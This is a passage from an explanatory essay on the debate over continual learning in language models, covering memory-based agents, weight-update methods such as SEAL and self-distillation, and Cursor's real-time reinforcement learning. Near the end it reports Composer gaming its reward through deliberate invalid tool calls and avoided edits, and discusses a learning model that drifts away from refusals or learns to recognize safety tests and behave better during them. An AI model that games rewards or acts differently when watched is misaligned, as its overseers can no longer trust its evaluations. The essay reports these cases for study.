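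Kokotajlo expected superhuman programmers to speed up research on algorithms. AI would then take over the rest of AI research and speed it up further, so a discovery that seems four years away at today's pace might come within the same year. *AI 2027* describes a clumsy form of continual learning arriving first. Developers fine-tune the model every week, and eventually every day, on data that increasingly comes from its work in the real world. Better methods replace this a few months later.

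His argument assumes that research can speed up a great deal before continual learning works, though it doesn't require anyone to know how continual learning will work. That assumption is the weak point, because human researchers spend months on a problem and learn from failed experiments. If AI researchers need the same ability to make important discoveries, they can't be counted on to develop it, an objection Patel himself made in December 2025. The clumsy first version also has problems, since frequent fine-tuning risks the forgetting and gradual drift that researchers have found in networks trained on one task after another.

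### Greenblatt sees a difference of degree

Much like Patel, Greenblatt expected AI to begin transforming the world around 2032 and doubted that it would automate most white-collar work without further progress. But he disagreed about the cause. Patel had written that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning is not a "deliberate, adaptive process" like human learning. Greenblatt answered that it could be. His best guess was that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that the brain does this with something like a reinforcement learning update. The feedback sometimes comes from a colleague and sometimes from people's own judgment of the result, and a model could train on both.

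Patel saw two weaknesses in current models. They judge their own work unreliably, and they have low sample efficiency, meaning they need many examples to learn. Unreliable self-judgement does more harm in training than in ordinary use. A model trained on its own ratings of podcast clips could learn to choose clips that it rates highly but listeners ignore, so its ratings have to stay accurate even as it learns to score well on them. Low sample efficiency matters most when feedback is rare, as it often is at work.

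Whether the gap is one of degree affects the forecast, because developers can narrow such a gap by steady improvement. Patel's date assumed that someone would first have to find a way to make learning on the job possible. The two views may be hard to tell apart in practice, since a model that needs far more attempts than a job offers will look as if it can't learn at all.

Greenblatt also thought that models fail at many useful tasks, probably most, for other reasons. In programming, models still did worse than people who had three hours to work, usually because the models were poor at acting independently or got confused. This is a good objection to the claim that continual learning is the only bottleneck, because three hours leaves little time to learn on the job and a model can keep much of what happens in its context window. The comparison is weaker evidence about the work of an employee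 who has been with a firm for a year.

That autumn, Zvi wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that missing context and trouble with particular tasks, such as the details of using a computer, held models back more than a lack of intelligence did, especially outside programming. This partly supports Patel, but sometimes context is missing because the user hasn't given the model access to the right files, which is not a learning problem.

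### Would fine-tuning have solved Patel's own problem?

Patel's experience is good evidence that, in mid-2025, a keen user could not easily get a language model to improve as an employee does. It doesn't show why, or how common the problem is in other jobs. The rating of five out of ten is his own, and he was comparing the models with editors he already considered extremely good. Among the reactions Zvi collected, Matt Reardon accused Patel of assuming that work he knows well is harder than average to automate. Zvi thought that most office work is far less individual than making Patel's podcast. But Herbie Bradley said that most researchers he knew saw continual learning as a big problem to solve before AGI.

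Zvi called the co-writing example a "Skill Issue", meaning that Patel was using the model badly. If one rewritten paragraph was enough to improve its suggestions, Patel could save such corrections and put them in the context window at the start of every session. Patel does not report trying this in the essay. Good suggestions from the first paragraph would have meant that the model only lacked a record of what it had already been shown, while poor ones would have suggested that a few examples could not capture something about his style.

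The saxophone comparison does not help much here. Playing an instrument is hard to learn from written notes because it depends on breath and movement, but Patel had chosen podcast tasks because they consist of text. A user can also give a model whole examples and, as Zvi pointed out, restart the same "student" from the same state as many times as necessary. The comparison works better for skills people have but can't explain, such as sensing which moment of an interview will appeal to an audience.

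Greenblatt went further, saying that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the exact podcast tasks in the essay. An AI system could perhaps run the training itself, but companies did not offer this as an easy feature. In May, Douglas had similarly told Patel that a reinforcement learning loop built for the podcast would make models "incredible" at whatever Patel wanted, but that users had no way to set one up.

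They are probably right about the transcripts, because Patel publishes edited transcripts of his interviews, and each one could be paired with the automatic transcript of the same recording to make a fine-tuning example. Clips would be harder to train on. Audience figures could serve as a reward, but they also depend on the guest and the day's news, and each episode yields only a few clips. Essays would be harder still, because there are few of them and the only measure of their quality is Patel's opinion.

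Neither Greenblatt nor Douglas ran the experiment. Dennis and colleagues trained adapters on project conversations, and these preserved far more information than repeated summaries did. This suggests that fine-tuning could retain much of what Patel told a model, but their test measured recall of facts, and choosing a good clip takes judgement.

Fine-tuning would not have answered Patel's main complaint even if it had worked. A model fine-tuned on transcripts would get better at transcripts but then stop improving until someone trained it again, and he would need to set up separate training for clips. He and Bricken both describe a world in which someone has to prepare training for each task, but they disagree about how much white-collar work that can cover. Training a model to handle expense claims could pay for itself quickly because the claims look much alike at thousands of companies,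 but very few people need a model that knows what Patel's audience likes.

Patel made this point himself in his later essay. He wrote that the programming tool Cursor has a feature that keeps learning from its users, but the feature makes the same kind of prediction for all of them and handles more than 400 million requests a day. One person's session may contain enough for a human to learn from, but not enough to train a better model. He now called continual learning and sample efficiency "deeply connected problems", which brought him closer to Greenblatt's diagnosis.

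Zvi replied to the worry about cost by comparing it with what it takes to train a person. In many jobs, new employees aren't worth their pay for years, and after college an American doctor spends four years in medical school and four more in residency. A company that invested as much in one specialized model might get far better results than Patel did in a hundred hours. The comparison applies best to a large employer, which can copy the trained model for everyone who does the same job. Patel needed only one editor and could hire somebody who already knew most of the work.

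## Summer 2025: the reply that longer context and written memory will be enough

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, answered Patel on his blog, Interconnects. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* he argues that continual learning as Patel describes it makes no difference to the course AI is on. He thinks Patel wants language models to be more like people, and that the industry has outgrown that goal. He compares AI to aviation, saying that developers are no longer trying to build a bird but to turn the Wright brothers' aeroplane they already have into a Boeing 737 as fast as possible.

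Lambert writes about language model "systems", which include the software and data around the model. He says these systems will "of course" continually learn, but not like humans. On this view the weights can stay fixed, as long as the whole system behaves as if it had learned. He calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers from more useful work. He expects scaling to deliver "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

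Lambert attributes Patel's poor results to how new the technology is. Human work takes a great deal of context and quick thinking, and models were only starting to get both. ChatGPT's memory feature had become far more useful to him, and he expected the stronger models of the next 18 months to make it seem magical. He also repeats a question François Chollet, creator of the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, had asked Patel about how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly. There may be no difference within one session, and Patel had seen models improve within a session, but he complained that the improvement didn't carry over to the next.

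The two also want different things from AI. Lambert already considers today's models AGI and would rather have AI assist people than replace them, so it matters less to him that models lack the human ability to learn continually. He is also wary of continual learning. Transformer quotes his fear that a fast, personal feedback loop into a company's AI could have dystopian results, and he would prefer that companies not offer it to the public.

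### Amodei's case for context

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar answer in *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, when the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz (2025) read him part of Patel's essay. The interview premiered on 30 July, although Transformer dates the remark to August. Amodei said there was "maybe some evidence", which he did not describe, that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems" and would be solved by scale and a slightly different way of thinking, as he believed reasoning had been.

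He also argued that AI could transform the economy without continual learning. Ten million Nobel-winning biologists, he said, would still make many discoveries even if they could never read another textbook. Models do learn within the context window, and he saw no reason in principle why it couldn't be extended to 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He said longer context would fill many of the gaps but not all, and mentioned training methods that update the weights as another route.

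Amodei made a fuller case in February 2026, in an interview that Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He admitted that models need trillions of words of training and people do not, but said that a network starts with random weights, while a human brain starts with much of its structure in place. He therefore puts pretraining somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. He thought broad training plus in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, but said he didn't know for sure.

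Patel asked why companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use Slack if the models could learn on the fly. Amodei answered that the purpose is generalization. GPT-1 had trained mostly on fiction and did poorly on other text. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and could continue a list of house sizes and prices with a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that list. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way once the tasks are varied enough.

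Amodei's best example was programming. He hears few complaints that Anthropic's coding agent hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that programmers have an unusual advantage, because the code is a written memory of the work. Amodei took this as support for his view, because the model had read into its context window what a new engineer might spend six months learning. The exchange supports both of them. Reading can replace months on the job where somebody has already written down what matters, and Patel was asking how many other jobs are like that.

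Even in programming the evidence was mixed. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable and put them at 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

Amodei guessed that there was a roughly even chance of an AI matching, within one to three years, a video editor who had worked on Patel's show for six months. The AI would study old interviews, past edits and audience comments, and question Patel and his staff. Amodei thus expects it to learn in advance most of what a human editor picks up over time.

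### What a longer window costs

Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, which compares each token with every token before it to determine which ones are relevant, a process called attention. A text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons, so a text ten times as long requires a hundred times as many. The model also stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and these take up more of the processors' memory as the text grows. Amodei calls these engineering problems. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention*, agree that in-context learning over a lifetime would be a practical form of continual learning. But they argue that the quadratic growth in comparisons rules out ordinary attention on arbitrarily long texts.

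The length of the context window needed depends on what goes into it. If a person hears 100 million words in 80 years, they hear about 625,000 in six months, which would fit into a window of a million tokens. An agent's own work takes up far more room. Fifteen to twenty of the software conversations in Dennis and colleagues' test would fill the same window.

*The huge potential implications of long context inference*, published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, put the growth of context windows at 30 times a year. Epoch AI considered very long context a possible route to continual learning, provided that hardware and algorithms improved enough to make it affordable. But the largest windows have not grown that fast. According to Transformer, Google's old Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold about 2 million tokens, which is still around the upper end. Patel told Amodei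 that windows had grown quickly until 2023 and then stayed roughly the same size.

A model must also use what is in the window. In the comparison of 26 models described earlier, accuracy typically fell as the text grew. Amodei suggested that this happens when developers train a model on short texts and then offer it with a longer window. If so, training on longer texts should help. But each longer text uses more computation, and Patel pointed out that this leaves less for other examples.

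*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* includes a test closer to office work. An agent in a copy of Gmail had to carry out chains of steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Its whole history stayed in the context window, and a program checked the mailbox after each step. A model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on a stronger agent's successful attempts, completed 60% of single steps, 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. The researchers attribute the decline largely to the growing history. However, a model that failed each step at random 40% of the time would complete about 22% of three-step chains and fewer than 1% of ten-step chains, so the figures don't show that a longer history made each step harder.

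### Summaries, files and search

When the window is nearly full, the software can compact it by opening a new window with the model's summary of the work instead of the full history. Repeated summarizing of this kind lost a lot of information in Dennis and colleagues' test.

An agent can instead write notes to a file and reread them later. The notes stay word for word until somebody changes them, but an agent that keeps tidying them can lose details. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) compares two ways of keeping instructions up to date. GEPA repeatedly proposes complete new versions of the instructions, tests them on some tasks and keeps the best. ACE, the paper's own method, keeps a playbook of separate entries. A language model writes only the new entries, and ordinary code adds them, removes duplicates and records which entries have helped or done harm. This suits work with many small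 rules and exceptions, such as the paper's financial tasks, where a single set of instructions tends to lose some of them.

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, keeping separate entries didn't prevent ACE from forgetting. Its score rose during the finance stage and dropped as soon as biology began, though it was slightly more stable than GEPA, which also lost its finance gains when it moved on to biology. ACE may have discarded useful entries, or new entries may have interfered with old ones.

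Once a file is too long to reread in full, the software has to search it. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors a and b,

similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The software puts the entries with the highest similarity to the new task into the context window.

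### How a failed task can help with the next one

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Google Cloud AI Research, combined these parts into an agent that keeps lessons from its own attempts.

Suppose an agent has to report a shop's three most-searched products. It opens the unsorted table of searches and copies the first three rows. A language model acting as judge reads the request, the agent's steps and the final page, and labels the attempt a failure. The judge's instructions include a warning about this exact mistake.

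The model then writes up to three lessons from the failed attempt, without naming a particular website. One might be titled "Sort before reporting a ranking", followed by a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The software saves the lesson with the vector of the original request.

Later, someone asks which product has the most reviews. The software finds the most similar stored request, the one about searches, and adds the lessons from that attempt to the agent's instructions. Before each action, the agent has to discuss whether each lesson applies. This time it sorts the table by number of reviews and reads off the top row. Another round of judging and note-taking follows, and the agent's weights never change.

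However, the search compares a new request with earlier requests, not with the lessons themselves, and by default it retrieves only what the agent learned from the most similar task. It could therefore miss advice about sorting that would help with an unsorted list of invoices, because the request about invoices more closely resembles some other task.

### Whether agents improve over a series of tasks

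Ouyang and colleagues tested the agent on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-sharing site. The store began empty, the 684 tasks arrived one at a time, and the agent never saw a correct answer. They compared it with an agent without memory and with two rival methods, one that stored whole past attempts and one that stored routines from successful ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed.

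| Model | No memory | Better of the two rivals | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 46.3 |

The agent also took fewer steps. On a set of real programming problems, SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 54.0% to 57.4%.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% of the shopping tasks without memory. Choosing the best of five attempts raised this to 42.2%, while a single attempt with memory reached 49.7%. Memory containing only lessons from successful attempts reached 46.5%, so lessons from failures contributed a smaller part of the improvement. Including failed attempts lowered the score of the rival method that stored routines from 44.4% to 42.2%.

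The results also bear on Greenblatt's worry that models judge their own work unreliably. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality by flipping correct labels at random, and found similar results between 70% and 90% accuracy. But random errors do less harm than consistent ones. A judge that always accepted unsorted tables would fill the store with bad advice about sorting.

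There is less evidence that lessons carry over to unfamiliar work. Ouyang and colleagues report a notable gain on tasks that span several websites, but they tested only 29 such tasks. The agent completed one more than the better rival with Gemini 2.5 Flash, two more with Pro and one more with Claude. On another benchmark, Mind2Web, memory helped with individual steps on new kinds of website, but Flash finished only 1.6% of those tasks without an error, up from 1.0%.

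ACE produced a larger gain in the Gmail test, where its playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. At ten steps, however, every method's success rate was close to zero.

These experiments show that an agent with fixed weights can get better at a job by keeping notes. They don't show the months of continued improvement that Patel gets from his editors. The agent could record at most three lessons per attempt, or about two thousand across all 684 WebArena tasks, and it never had to remove any, so the test doesn't cover the problem of stale entries. But the models used on WebArena date from the first half of 2025, and stronger ones may write and use notes better.

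### Skills that are hard to write down

Patel's saxophone comparison assumes that some skills cannot be fully conveyed in words. *Why we need continual learning*, an article by the venture capital firm a16z, likewise argues that in-context learning is enough when the answer already exists somewhere, but that models may have to change their weights to absorb knowledge "too tacit to express in language".

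*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests this most closely with companies' annual reports. The model read a report and predicted whether the company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It went through the years 2015 to 2020 in order, and at each year the researchers tested it on earlier and later years. A single report is very weak evidence of where the share price will go, so the model had to combine evidence from hundreds of them. Before any training, it was right about half the time.

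GEPA and ACE both did worse on future years. GEPA mostly added general advice about financial analysis that wasn't specific to any year. A method that updated the weights but held the model close to its earlier predictions did better. Near the end of the sequence, it reached about 62% on future years, but few of those years were left to test by then, so one unusual year could have raised the figure.

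This supports the objection for tasks in which the useful pattern is faint and spread over many examples. But the researchers also found that a simple rule, reading only the relevant sections of a report, could make a profit. GEPA failed to find this rule even though it is easy to write down. Changing the weights didn't guarantee success either, since ordinary reinforcement learning also lost accuracy when the rewards were this noisy.

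Written memory can cause problems even with plain facts. In another test, the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. It learned more of the changes with GEPA than with any other method, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA chose its instructions by testing them only on changed facts, so it did not screen out instructions that made answers about unchanged facts worse. All these tests used a small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and a larger model might do better.

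Patel's own problem is not much like either shares or Wikipedia facts. An editor's sense of which moment will appeal to an audience might be a faint pattern of the same kind, or a few dozen good and bad examples might convey most of it.

Byrnes makes a more basic objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He argues that a model learning from its context can only choose among explanations its training prepared it to consider. If somebody founds a truly new field of knowledge, the right ideas lie far outside that range, and a longer context window doesn't change that. Amodei's house-price example doesn't answer this objection, because linear regression was a familiar pattern even if the numbers were new. The experiments on written memory don't answer it either, because they all involve familiar kinds of work such as using websites, fixing code and reading financial reports.

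## June 2025 onward: training a deployed model on what it has just learned

Patel had doubted that a model could turn his feedback into practice problems and train on them. Researchers at MIT published a method much like this in June 2025, the same month as his essay. They and others have since tried several ways of training new material into a finished model. It is difficult both to make the model retain the material and to avoid damaging what it already knows.

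### A model that writes its own training data

Fine-tuning a model on a short text teaches it little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on a passage from SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages with questions about them. They then asked the model the questions about that passage without showing it the text. It answered 33.5% correctly, compared with 32.7% before the training.

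Their method, SEAL, makes the model rewrite the passage first:

1. The model reads a passage and lists several things that follow from it. Zweiger and colleagues call this list a self-edit.
2. The software trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score becomes the reward for the list.
4. After trying five lists for each of 50 passages, the researchers keep the best one for each passage and fine-tune the original model to write lists like those.

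The model is rewarded for writing useful training data and gets better at this over repeated rounds. After two rounds, the researchers tested it on 200 new passages. They trained it on these either one at a time, starting afresh for each, or all together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
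| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and lists by the model before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and lists by the model after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

With single passages, about half of the improvement came from having a list at all and half from learning to write better ones. With 200 passages together, having a list accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. More than half of the answers were still wrong, although Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the model understands its passages well when they are in the context window.

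In a second test, a model with 1 billion weights was given a few solved examples of a visual puzzle from the ARC benchmark. Its self-edit specified training settings, such as whether to make extra examples by rotating the grids and how long to train on them. The model solved none of the puzzles without this extra training. Its own settings worked in 20% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 72.5% afterwards. Hand-designed settings reached 100%, but only because Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles those settings could solve. The test was small, with eight puzzles and five attempts at each, and it measured how well the model chose training settings, so it provides little evidence about reasoning.

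SEAL takes a lot of computation because every reward requires training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit. One round of 750 trials took about six hours on two H100 processors. The reward also depends on having questions with known answers about each passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. Patel would need something similar, because his comments on an essay don't include test questions.

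SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting either. When the researchers updated one model on eight passages in turn, its scores on the earlier ones declined gradually but didn't collapse. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including the software around the model. Both projects, however, limited self-edits to training data and settings.

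### Updating a few memory slots

Networks forget largely because the same weights encode many different things. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, tried to confine each new fact to weights that the model seldom uses for anything else.

The model has 1.3 billion weights. Its memory layer is an ordinary layer with part replaced by a table of a million slots, each holding a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. For every token, the model makes four lookups. Each lookup finds the 32 slots whose keys match best and blends their values, so a token uses at most 128 of the million slots.

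Training every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some of those slots do general work such as handling grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (slot's share of lookups in the new batch) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of sample batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n is how many of them use the slot. Suppose two slots each receive 1% of the lookups for a new fact. If all 1,000 ordinary batches use the first slot, its score is 0.01 × log(1) = 0. If only nine use the second, its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046. The software updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

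In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with 64 rewordings of each fact in a batch. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, then dropped by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught it the new facts at least as well. Each method used the optimizer that suited it best, but the model also forgot less with sparse memory fine-tuning when all three methods used the same one.

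An update made entirely of rewordings of one fact is unusually narrow, which makes forgetting worse. Lin and colleagues therefore also trained on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia articles, with more varied practice text for each. In this test, full fine-tuning and LoRA learned as much as the sparse method but still forgot more.

The method needs a model with memory layers, which few models have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds the layers to an already pretrained model. It reports fast learning with minimal forgetting on two sets of factual questions, whereas full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged the model's arithmetic reasoning. Neither paper shows that a few hundred slots could hold a skill such as choosing podcast clips, which may depend on much more of the network than a fact does.

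### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training examples come from. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, with supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates answers from elsewhere. They trained dozens of versions of a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The two methods reached similar accuracy on the new tasks, but supervised fine-tuning substantially lowered scores on six older benchmarks, while reinforcement learning left them nearly unchanged.

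They explain this by how far each method moves the model from its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers that the model already gives, so it tends towards about 86% A and 14% B. If the examples for supervised fine-tuning all happen to use B, the model moves towards 100% B. Both versions are now always right, but the second has changed much more. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change:

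KL = sum over answers y of q(y) × log[q(y) / p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y before training and q(y) is its probability afterwards. The divergence is 0.36 for the first version and 2.30 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning arrives at the correct solution with the smallest divergence.

They tested the idea on a small network that had learned to recognize both clothing and handwritten digits. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. Divergence on the digits predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Swapping p and q in the formula raised this to 0.96. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

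The researchers then fine-tuned the network on the correct labels closest to its existing answers. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that staying close to earlier behaviour is what limits forgetting, and that reinforcement learning is just one way to do it. Reinforcement learning preserved old abilities about as well when it rewarded correct answers and ignored wrong ones, so learning from mistakes does not explain its advantage.

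Divergence predicted forgetting less well in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know whether the relationship holds in the largest models or why a larger divergence damages old knowledge.

Reinforcement learning is limited as a way of adding knowledge. A model that has never heard of an event is unlikely to describe it correctly by chance, so there may be no good attempts to reward. Reinforcement learning also needs a score for each attempt, which users rarely provide.

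### Training a model to act as if it still had the context

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on its own attempts without a reward. The assistant described earlier switches from os.path to pathlib only while a request or an example is in its context window. Self-distillation trains the assistant to behave without the example as it would with the example in context.

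The "student" is given only the programmer's request and starts writing code. The "teacher" is a copy of the same model with the example also in its context window. For each token the student writes, the teacher computes the probability of every possible token at that position. If the student writes "import os", for example, the teacher gives "pathlib" a higher probability at that point. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token, and eventually the example is no longer necessary. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had compared this missing step to sleep.

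The method depends on a good teacher. In a test of choosing software tools, a model with 7 billion parameters was right 42% of the time, and 100% when it had a suitable example in context. The teacher also diverged less from the original model (0.68) than a model trained with supervised fine-tuning did (1.26).

Shenfeld and colleagues next taught the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its pretraining. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the first column, an answer counts as correct only if every detail is right.

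| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Correct article in the context window | 91 | 100 |

A model trained by self-distillation did almost as well as a model given the right article to consult. In another test, a model trained the same way learned to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medicine, one after another. It kept each skill as it learned the next, while a model trained by supervised fine-tuning got worse at each task once it moved on.

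Self-distillation's advantage over supervised fine-tuning grew with model size. On chemistry questions, it did worse with a model of 3 billion weights, but scored 4 points higher with 7 billion and 7 points higher with 14 billion. Larger models learn more from an example in context, so they make better teachers. This partly supports Lambert's and Amodei's expectation that scale will help, although they were thinking mainly of models with fixed weights. It also suggests that better in-context learning and weight updates can work together.

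Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. Some forgetting remained. The student also picked up habits that made sense only for the teacher, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when there was no text. The training examples came from experts or prepared questions. The researchers left learning from user conversations to future work, so they did not test the kind of material that Patel's hundred hours of corrections would have provided.

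Other researchers soon disputed how well self-distillation protects old knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the teacher feedback such as error messages. It reports that, after training on programming problems, this approach balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. By contrast, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Denser ≠ Better* that continual training with the same method caused more forgetting than GRPO and sometimes collapsed. They attribute this partly to a feedback loop in which small flaws grow as they pass back and forth between teacher and student.

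These results show that training a model on its own attempts is not enough to prevent forgetting. They are still compatible with *RL's Razor*, because Wang and colleagues also found that models that forgot more had drifted further from their earlier responses. The group recommends self-distillation only where the teacher is stable and its token-by-token feedback is reliable. *iSDFT*, a follow-up from September 2026, cites further work on when the method damages reasoning or earlier abilities.

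An online essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, argues that continual learning through weight updates may be closer than most people assume, if the new techniques scale. Most of the experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Cursor has since trained a far larger programming model partly with self-distillation, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. When the model tried to call a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor gave the teacher a list of the available tools and trained the student on that one step. This shows that the technique is practical at a large scale, but Cursor did this training before release and doesn't report how much the technique contributed or how much the model forgot.

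### A commercial model that learns from its users

Cursor updates a released model based on how people use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an update cycle of about five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026.

Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version of Composer and turns their reactions into rewards. A reward can depend on whether an edit stays in the user's code or whether the user sends an annoyed reply. The company then updates all the model's weights, runs automated tests to check that the new version isn't worse, and releases it. Because this cycle is short, the responses used for training come from the same model being trained, or nearly the same one.

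The updated Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often than the existing version's, while dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates produced them or whether improvement continued afterwards. Still, the results show that reinforcement learning from ordinary use can improve a commercial product.

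Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. It also began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to catch than a simulation would, but engineers still had to find and fix both problems.

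Like the Cursor feature that Patel described, Composer learns from all its users together, so one person's correction has little effect. Jackson and colleagues say they are still exploring versions for particular organizations.

### Why most developers still freeze the weights

A separate adapter for each user would take little storage, but training them all would take a lot of computation. At the speed of the SEAL experiments, updating a 7-billion-weight model once a day for each of a million users would occupy about 670 H100 processors around the clock, and the leading models are more than a hundred times larger. A developer would also have a million slightly different models to test. If an update went wrong, the developer would have to find out which user's model had changed and why.

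Training one shared model on everybody's conversations is cheaper per user, but then anyone can influence it, deliberately or not. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical programming assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it. Composer's habit of asking questions was a milder change of this kind, since it also came from ordinary use and an imperfect reward.

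The article also points out that safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so a model can forget it like any other ability. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Safety tests are another obstacle. In a January 2026 discussion in Davos, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, warned that earlier tests may no longer be valid once a model keeps learning, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026). Transformer credits the warning to Choi, but Bengio was replying to her. Choi was arguing for continual learning, and said that machine learning courses treat mixing training and testing as "almost a sin", whereas a baby has to learn in real life from its first day.

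Choi answered Bengio that a model could stay safe if its developers taught it human norms and values from the start, so that everything it learned later built on them. Bengio asked how this would deal with a model that understood human values but had learned to pursue something slightly different. Choi replied that AI should balance many goals, as people do, rather than maximize a single reward. Her answer describes a safe learner but doesn't include a way for developers to check whether earlier tests still apply.

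Regulators face the same difficulty. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes a model that passes an audit of whether it can help with biological weapons, then gradually gains relevant abilities while working in a pharmaceutical company. Rules based on what a model could do when first sold might miss this. Constant retesting would help, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model learning from every interaction could also learn to recognize tests and behave better during them. Cursor's approach avoids some of these problems because each version stays fixed while the company tests it, but five hours is only enough for automated checks, not for weeks of probing by outside experts.

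The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that passed its tests, logging what it learns, and separating the parts that learn from those that keep it safe. Research on forgetting offers a starting point for the first and third proposals. KL divergence could measure drift, and sparse memory fine-tuning already freezes most of the network, although a changed memory slot can still affect how the model answers. But the benchmarks that Lin and colleagues and both of Shenfeld's teams used cover general knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions. None measures whether a model still refuses dangerous requests after an update.

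## September 2025: Sutton argues that language models predict people, not the world

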